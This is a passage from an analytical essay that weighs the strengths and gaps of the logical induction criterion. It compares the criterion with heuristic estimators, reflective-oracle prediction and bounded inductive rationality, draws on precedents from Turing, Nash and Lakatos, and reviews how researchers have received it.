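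A general estimator would also lack some of a logical inductor's virtues. More arguments can make its estimates worse. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1, and the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A is 1 raises the estimate to 1, but if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the new estimate is further from the true sum. Someone who chooses which arguments to present can usually mislead the estimator in this way.

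The presumption of independence can also make an estimator certain of something false. Applied to Fermat's last theorem, it implies that two positive cubes almost surely add up to a third cube somewhere, with about three examples expected among numbers up to a million, but there are none. An argument that any large solution must come from a smaller one brings the probability down from 1 to 0. Until somebody finds that argument, a purely deductive estimator can't learn from a failed search for examples that its assumptions may be wrong. A logical inductor can learn from such failures, and it can't stay certain forever of anything its axioms don't prove.

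### Patterns with gaps in them

Some rules predict only part of what happens, like the rule that every even bit repeats the one before it. Vanessa Kosoy's *Forecasting Using Incomplete Models* (2017) treats such a rule, called an incomplete model, as a set of probability distributions. The model is correct if the true distribution is in the set. Kosoy showed how to make forecasts that converge to agreement with every correct model on a given list. Like the theorems about logical inductors, this result guarantees convergence but doesn't bound how long it takes.

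Kusum obtained a bound that holds at every moment by turning an incomplete hypothesis into a complete one. The complete hypothesis follows the rule wherever the rule makes a prediction and copies a universal predictor's forecasts everywhere else, so it differs from the predictor only where the rule applies. As with Solomonoff's predictor, the length of the rule's description limits the predictor's total disadvantage. If the rule about even bits is true and takes 100 bits to describe, including the fixed overhead, the predictor gives the correct even bit a probability of one half or less at most 100 times, even if an opponent chooses the odd bits.

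For this to work, the class of hypotheses that the predictor covers must include those that refer to its own forecasts, which can lead to paradox. A program could check whether it will output 1 with a probability above one half, and then do the opposite. These programs consult a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that may answer at random when the probability is exactly at the threshold. If it answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability one half, and the answers are consistent.

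This limit on errors applies to a predictor that no program can run exactly. Kusum notes that one can choose a reflective oracle that is limit computable, but the objection from Mercier and colleagues then applies, because nobody can tell how close an approximation has come. The predictor also forecasts sequences of bits, and the theory doesn't require its forecasts to agree with proofs about what the bits represent. The theory fills the gap about rates for an ideal predictor but not for a limited reasoner.

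Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, used reflective oracles to design an agent that predicts its own actions along with everything else. It does this with a reflective universal inductor, a predictor that covers all computable worlds, including ones that contain similar agents. The agent chooses by evidential decision theory, so two identical agents can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma because each treats its own choice as evidence about the other's.

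This gives a definite but perhaps unreliable answer about untaken actions. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, their agents come close to an equilibrium in which each does what is best by its own beliefs. But an agent that always takes the five dollars because it expects nothing from the ten is also doing what is best by its own beliefs. Bounded inductive rationality deals with that case more directly, because it requires the agent to try taking the ten.

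The table compares these theories with logical induction on the four main gaps.

| Theory | Constraints on a single day | Known rates | Untaken actions | Computability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical induction | None | None from the criterion; LIA caps each trader's gains | Beliefs about them can stay wrong forever | Computable, but LIA is impractically slow |
| Bounded inductive rationality | None | None from the definition; the auction caps total overestimation | Have no defined reward; the agent tests hypotheses that promise more | Computable, in slightly more time than its hypotheses |
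| Heuristic estimators | Estimates add up and obey every proof supplied | None in general | Not covered | Meant to be efficient, but no general estimator is known |
| Prediction with reflective oracles | Probabilities for the next bit add up | Total error capped by the length of the rule | Not covered by Kusum; Meulemans and colleagues treat actions as evidence | Programs can approximate it, but with unknown accuracy |

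## How should gaps be weighed against successes?

Someone who calls the criterion the right definition of good reasoning may mean that it is *necessary* (every good reasoner meets it), *sufficient* (whatever meets it reasons well), or *complete* (an account of good reasoning needs nothing else). An objection can refute one of these claims without refuting another.

| Claim | What would refute it | Complaints that bear on it |
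|---|---|---|
| Necessary | A good reasoner who fails the criterion | It condemns a logical inductor's own limit beliefs and some averages of two inductors |
| Sufficient | A bad reasoner who meets it | An inductor may pay a dollar for "0 = 1" for 10¹⁰⁰ days, or end up 99% sure that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent |
| Complete | A question about good reasoning that it leaves open | It doesn't settle what to think about next, how to invent a theory, or how to act in Newcomb's problem |

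A complete definition of good reasoning must also be sufficient, because a bad reasoner who met it would lack something the definition left out. But a definition could identify good beliefs perfectly and still not address which question to work on.

Satisfying the criterion is not sufficient for good reasoning, because an inductor can satisfy it and still assign too high a probability to "0 = 1". Theorems about inductors' other good properties cannot change that. The criterion is also incomplete, since Garrabrant and colleagues list desiderata that it does not meet. Neither failure counts much against their claim, because they claimed to capture only a portion of good reasoning, and in 2017 they called logical induction a first step. It is still worth arguing about whether the criterion is a core that a full account of good reasoning would keep and add to. That would require the criterion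 to be necessary, or very nearly so.

### What the theorems support

The theorems show that a reasoner who meets the criterion has good properties. This doesn't establish that the criterion is necessary for good reasoning, which would require showing that every good reasoner meets it.

A reasoner can have most of the properties that people admire in logical inductors without being one. Suppose a logical inductor is altered so that its price for one proved theorem approaches a dollar too slowly, as 1 − 1/n does. The altered market keeps its coherent limit, its early belief in theorems and its calibration, because all of these allow an error that shrinks to zero. But it fails the criterion, because the shortfalls add up to an unlimited profit for a trader.

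Slides that Critch presented for Garrabrant and colleagues list short sets of axioms as the minimal conditions for being an ideal chooser or an ideal Bayesian, but for logical uncertainty the entry is "???". *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction*, an online post, describes a theorem that would fill this gap by showing that any method with the good properties is equivalent to a market of traders.

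The post proves a weaker claim, that the prices of any logical inductor are also the prices of some market containing every efficient trader. The proof adds one more trader, which takes the opposite side of everyone else's trades. The inductor's prices limit what the others can gain, and therefore what the extra trader can lose, so with a large enough budget it never goes broke. The proof works even for the inductor that overpays for "0 = 1", though the extra trader might need more than 10¹⁰⁰ dollars. The theorem describes logical inductors neatly, but it assumes the criterion, so it gives no new reason to think that good reasoners must meet it.

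The direct argument that good reasoning must satisfy the criterion is that a good reasoner shouldn't lose unlimited amounts of money to a strategy that is easy to compute. This is persuasive when the trader collects its winnings, but Diffractor's trader, which exploits the limit beliefs, never collects them.

The successes can still count in a looser way. When one short requirement yields ten properties that nobody wrote into it, it is less likely to be an arbitrary invention. Critch hadn't expected a solution of this kind for at least a decade. (Another researcher recalled that some people already had a strong intuition that an asymptotic method would work.)

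This is somewhat less surprising, though, given that the ban on exploitation covers infinitely many traders. If lacking some property would let an efficient trader profit without limit, the ban guarantees that property, whether or not anybody had thought of it. The one-sentence requirement therefore includes a separate demand for each such property.

It is still surprising that one program can meet all these demands at once, including those about its own beliefs, without paradox. But according to the slides, Brouwer's theorem allows an algorithm to satisfy "a fairly arbitrary set" of conditions against exploitation. If so, the existence of LIA is only weak evidence that these particular conditions are the right ones.

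### How many successes are there?

The usual count is ten, for the desiderata that follow from the other two. But several of the ten come in a package. In the appendix to *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues set out which theorems need a trader of their own and which are corollaries:

- Introspection comes from applying the theorems about provable sentences to sentences about the inductor's own prices.
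- Self-trust comes from theorems about expected values, which in turn rest on the theorems about convergence and coherence.
- Non-dogmatism about single sentences is a special case of non-dogmatism about whole theories, since a theory can consist of one sentence.

Even the theorem about believing provable sentences early is a special case of the one about digits of pi, because a list of provable sentences counts as a "random-looking" list in which 100% of the sentences are true. The ten properties fall roughly into four groups: coherence together with self-knowledge, learning frequencies, calibration, and not ruling things out without proof. Approximate Bayesianism draws on more than one of these.

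The length of the list is also a choice. Critch's slides list 13 desiderata, and the paper lists 17. By the paper's verdicts, the criterion meets nine on the shorter list and 12 on the longer one, which is a third more successes for the same criterion. Some entries also come from the authors' own circle. For example, the earliest formal statement they knew of for the seventh desideratum was Abram Demski's, from 2012. But most of the list goes back to people like Good, Gaifman and Savage, who could not have tailored it to suit logical induction, and the authors reported the criterion's failures alongside its successes.

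A theorem can also guarantee less than the informal desideratum it is meant to capture. To explain approximate coherence, Garrabrant and colleagues use a program that can't output both 0 and 1 on the input 7. A reasoner who sees this should give the claim that it outputs 0 and the claim that it outputs 1 probabilities that add up to at most 1, even before she can run the program. Their theorem covers the claims about input n on day n only once n is large enough, so it guarantees nothing about input 7.

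The guarantee for calibration is even weaker. Ideally, about 80% of the claims priced at 80 cents would be true. But if the deductive process settles claims slowly, the general theorem guarantees only that an inductor's average error keeps returning to near zero, and the error may grow in between. According to the slides, a gambler can avoid exploitation while being calibrated only about bets that settle quickly enough.

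### A calculation with invented numbers

A small Bayesian calculation shows how much these points matter. All the numbers in it are invented. The hypothesis is that the criterion is a core of good reasoning in the sense above, and it starts with a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Each piece of evidence changes the odds by a *likelihood ratio*:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the hypothesis is true) / (chance of the evidence if it is false).

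Suppose a group of successes like those above has an 80% chance of turning up if the criterion is a core and a 40% chance if it isn't.

| Evidence | Chance if a core | Chance if not | Likelihood ratio | Odds after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Four groups of successes | 80% each | 40% each | 16 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| No computable timetable for theorems | 100% | 100% | 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
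| A rival solves the five-and-ten problem | 30% | 60% | 1/2 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| The criterion condemns its own limit beliefs | 20% | 60% | 1/3 | 2 to 3 | 40% |

The missing timetable doesn't bear on whether the criterion is a core, because no computable reasoner with coherent limit beliefs can have such a timetable. The same is true of another missing guarantee that critics have wanted, a single limit on how far any trader can multiply its money. A commenter in the online discussion *some criticisms of the logical induction paper* explained why it is unreasonable to require this. Suppose that exactly one of a thousand claims is true, that nothing distinguishes them, and that each costs a tenth of a cent. Some trader's program happens to name the true one, and that trader multiplies its money by a thousand. With a million claims, another trader does a thousand times better.

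The five-and-ten problem counts against the criterion because *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* solves it from a different starting point, which makes it a little more likely that a full account will start somewhere else too. A gap that nobody has filled or proved unavoidable also counts against the criterion, but less. One example is the lack of convergence rates for narrow classes of sentences. If the chance of seeing this gap were 80% when a full account will start from the criterion and 90% when it will start somewhere else, the gap would lower the final 40% to 37%.

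How the successes are counted affects the result most. If all ten were separate, their combined ratio would be 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the hypothesis would have a probability of 99.6% before the complaints and 98% after them. If they are counted as four groups, the final probability is 40%. Once one property in a group holds, the others were going to hold anyway, so each of them has a ratio of 1, like the missing timetable. Counting every theorem as a separate confirmation is therefore a mistake that outweighs both of the serious complaints in the table.

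The table leaves out the gaps in rival theories, which matter if the question is which theory to work on. It also counts theorems as new evidence. A perfect Bayesian would already know everything that follows from the criterion, so only a reasoner with logical uncertainty would need this kind of calculation.

### Turing's machines and the argument from agreement

Other exact definitions of vague ideas have succeeded in spite of gaps. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each proposed a definition of the functions that a person can calculate by following rules. Church used a notation for building functions out of other functions, and Turing described a simple machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Emil Post independently proposed something close to Turing's machine in the same year. All three definitions pick out exactly the same functions, even though Church's looks quite different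 from the other two.

Nobody can prove the *Church–Turing thesis*, that these are all the functions a person could calculate by rules, because calculating by rules is an informal idea. People accept it in large part because the definitions agree. Kurt Gödel found Church's proposal unconvincing despite that agreement, and accepted it only after reading Turing's analysis of what a clerk with pencil and paper can do.

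Turing's definition ignores running time. It counts a function as computable even if working out a single value would take longer than the age of the universe. People complain about the same sort of defect in logical induction, but it did Turing's definition little harm. In the 1960s computer scientists built a theory of efficient computation on that definition by counting a Turing machine's steps.

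An earlier candidate for a definition of calculability did much worse. The *primitive recursive* functions are those that can be computed with loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. They include addition, multiplication, powers and tests for prime numbers, and logicians proved a great deal about them. In 1928 Wilhelm Ackermann published a function that anyone can calculate by following rules but that grows too fast to be primitive recursive. That one example showed that the definition did not cover everything calculable, however many functions it did cover.

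So the precedent favors forgiving a definition for questions it doesn't address, but taking seriously any cases it wrongly excludes. It also shows that logical induction is less robust to changes in its details than Turing's definition. A Turing machine with a second tape or a bigger alphabet still computes the same functions, whereas limiting traders to linear time instead of polynomial time changes which markets meet the criterion. Two logical inductors can also assign different probabilities forever to a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor disprove.

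One participant in the online discussion hoped that logical induction would come to have "multiple surprisingly equivalent definitions", as Solomonoff's theory does. Another suggested weighting traders by the length of their programs, but did not know whether inductors based on different programming languages would then be similar.

There are some hints of agreement from infra-Bayesianism, a theory of agents whose hypotheses may leave parts of the world unspecified, which was developed for different problems. According to *new paper infra bayesian decision estimation theory*, a forum announcement of work on limiting such agents' regret, the algorithm that achieves the limit forms its beliefs much as a logical inductor does and then acts on them. This is encouraging, but a resemblance between algorithms doesn't prove that two definitions agree. It also isn't an independent discovery in the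 way that Church's and Turing's were, because the lead author, Diffractor, already knew logical induction well.

### Nash equilibrium and the threat nobody tests

Game theory has a closer parallel. John Nash proposed in 1950 that a set of strategies, one for each player, is an *equilibrium* if no player could do better by changing only her own. In symbols, for every player i and every alternative strategy t,

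uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(t, s₋ᵢ),

where uᵢ is player i's payoff, sᵢ is her strategy and s₋ᵢ stands for everybody else's. Nash used a fixed-point theorem to prove that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may randomize, much as the authors of LIA used one to find prices.

The definition allows too much. Suppose that a firm is deciding whether to enter a market that another firm already controls.

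| What happens | Newcomer's payoff | Incumbent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer stays out | 0 | 2 |
| Newcomer enters, incumbent shares the market | 1 | 1 |
| Newcomer enters, incumbent starts a price war | −1 | −1 |

In one equilibrium, the newcomer enters and the incumbent shares the market. In another, the incumbent plans a price war and the newcomer stays out. The newcomer would lose by entering, and the incumbent loses nothing by planning a war it never has to fight. Yet if the newcomer did enter, the incumbent would rather share.

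Reinhard Selten dealt with this in 1965 by requiring that strategies also be in equilibrium in parts of the game that play never reaches. In 1975 he added a test in which players make every possible move with some tiny probability, so that empty threats are sometimes tested. Game theorists kept Nash's condition and added others to it.

The five-and-ten problem has the same structure. The rich trader's bet that the ten-dollar bill will pay nothing survives, like the incumbent's threat, because nobody tests it. Occasional exploration plays the part of Selten's small mistakes, though a real agent bears the consequences of its experiments. On this reading, the problem calls for an extra condition on agents and needn't discredit the criterion as a theory of belief. The reading would be easier to accept if somebody had found that condition. The best solution so far replaces the criterion and no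 longer assigns a price to every sentence.

Nash's condition turned out to be necessary in fewer cases than people had assumed. In 1984 Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently showed that players can be rational, know that the others are, know that the others know it, and so on, and still not play an equilibrium, because their guesses about each other may not match. The condition is necessary for something more specific, a prediction that all the players could know in advance and still want to follow.

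The logical induction criterion may need a similar restriction. The case for requiring good reasoners to meet it is weak when they face a single known stream of proofs, and stronger when their method has to run forever and cope with any deductive process.

### Fish, whales and limit beliefs

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap set out standards for this kind of work in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). He called it *explication*, meaning the replacement of a vague concept with an exact one. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to take over most of its uses. It should also be exact, fruitful, and as simple as the other requirements permit. A concept in logic is fruitful if it leads to many theorems.

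Carnap didn't require a new concept to agree with the old one in every case. People once called whales fish. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept of fish that excludes whales, and they were right to, because the remaining animals have much more in common.

By these standards the criterion is exact and clearly fruitful, which is the main argument for it in "Logical Induction". It is also fairly simple, apart from a few arbitrary choices such as polynomial time. It is weakest on similarity, because people mostly judge reasoning at a particular time and the criterion can't be used for that. It is a much better replacement for the idea of a good long-run method of forming beliefs.

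Carnap accepted that a precise definition may exclude things the everyday word covers, as the zoological definition of fish excludes whales, if the new concept is more useful. This helps defend some of the logical induction criterion's awkward exclusions. Excluding the average of two logical inductors looks justified, because that average can be badly calibrated. Nobody has found a comparable benefit from excluding a logical inductor's limit beliefs, the ones it converges to over time.

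P. F. Strawson objected to Carnap that replacing a concept doesn't answer the questions people asked using the old one. That is a fair warning for anyone who hopes to use logical induction to answer a question about a single day's beliefs.

### Repairs and evasions

Imre Lakatos studied what mathematicians do when a counterexample turns up. His *Proofs and Refutations*, which first appeared in the 1960s, follows an imaginary class discussing Euler's formula for solids with flat faces:

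vertices − edges + faces = 2.

For a cube, the number of vertices minus edges plus faces is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But for a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle, it is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

One response is to declare that the hollow cube was never a proper solid. Lakatos called this *monster-barring*. It saves the formula, but nobody learns anything, and the definition of a solid has to change again when the next counterexample appears. He preferred to go through the proof and find the step that fails for the counterexample. The standard proof removes one face and flattens the rest of the surface onto a plane, which is impossible for the hollow cube because its surface is in two separate pieces. Adding the explicit condition that the surface can be flattened this way gives a true theorem and shows why the hollow cube is different.

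Defenders of logical induction could respond in either way. Dismissing Diffractor's result because limit beliefs aren't computable would be monster-barring, and it wouldn't help for long, because the constant prices for a hidden coin are computable and fail too. The weaker criterion is a better response. It changes the rule that causes the trouble, which counts gains no trader can collect, and it leads to a new claim about which methods succeed everywhere. This is a real repair because that claim could be proved false, but the repair is incomplete until someone publishes a proof that the claim is true.

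The reply that the criterion judges a whole reasoning process, not its beliefs on a single day, is harder to classify. It is honest if the people who give it also stop offering the criterion as an account of how confident to be in a conjecture today, but it is an evasion if they apply the criterion to short-run beliefs to attract interest and only to long-run behavior when answering objections.

### What people in the field have made of it

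Outside experts have disagreed about the theory's importance. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), a very positive review of logical induction by an outstanding machine-learning researcher was one of the main reasons it granted the institute (MIRI) $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy had given MIRI $500,000 the year before, with strong reservations. Even after the review, its advisers' opinions, on balance, left it skeptical of MIRI's research as a whole. A former MIRI researcher has since called the institute's wider program of foundational work a failure, while counting logical induction as some progress.

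*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* treats the gaps as a reason to improve the theory. It credits logical inductors with avoiding a mistake in earlier models, which treated the output of an unfinished calculation as if it were random. But it notes that the theory puts no upper limit on what a reasoner with bounded resources can do.

The sharpest disagreement is about whether an asymptotic result should encourage anyone who wants a practical method. One participant in the online discussion defended the 2016 paper by pointing out that much of theoretical computer science is asymptotic. Choosing the neural network that best fits the data has good theoretical guarantees but is too hard to do exactly, so engineers use a rough substitute, which works remarkably well. Perhaps logical induction has efficient substitutes too.

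Another participant replied that asymptotic results are encouraging only in fields where they usually come with good finite ones. The participant argued that here a timetable for convergence is known to be impossible, so logical induction is more like a slow algorithm for a problem proved to have no fast one. This reply is right about coherent limit beliefs but less convincing about patterns like "this program always outputs 0, 1 or 2", since no theorem rules out learning many of them quickly.

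A critic also argued that if LIA stopped adding traders after some unimaginably large number, it would no longer be a logical inductor, but nobody would ever see it behave differently. So if a method like LIA worked well in practice, its success would have to come from something other than meeting the criterion. A defender answered that each guarantee would still hold as long as the trader that profits from the corresponding mistake is on the list, because the market will then learn not to make it. That is true, but then the success comes from the choice of traders and their budgets rather than from the criterion.

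One researcher who uses logical inductors to study decisions expected practical systems to come "close enough" to satisfying the criterion for many of its lessons to carry over, but said this was mostly intuition. Another researcher who works with the theory thought it unlikely that any practical algorithm would closely resemble a logical inductor, because finding stable prices is so hard. These views are compatible, since a system could avoid exploitation without running an internal market.

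The criterion doesn't define "close enough", and no finite record of forecasts can show whether a system meets the criterion. To test the idea, one would have to name some traders, set a limit on what each may win, and let them bet against the system. Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a related experiment, which would take a narrow domain and a collection of very fast traders, use standard optimization methods to find roughly stable prices, and check whether the prices come to respect logical patterns. In 2016 they called this an empirical question that remained to be tested.
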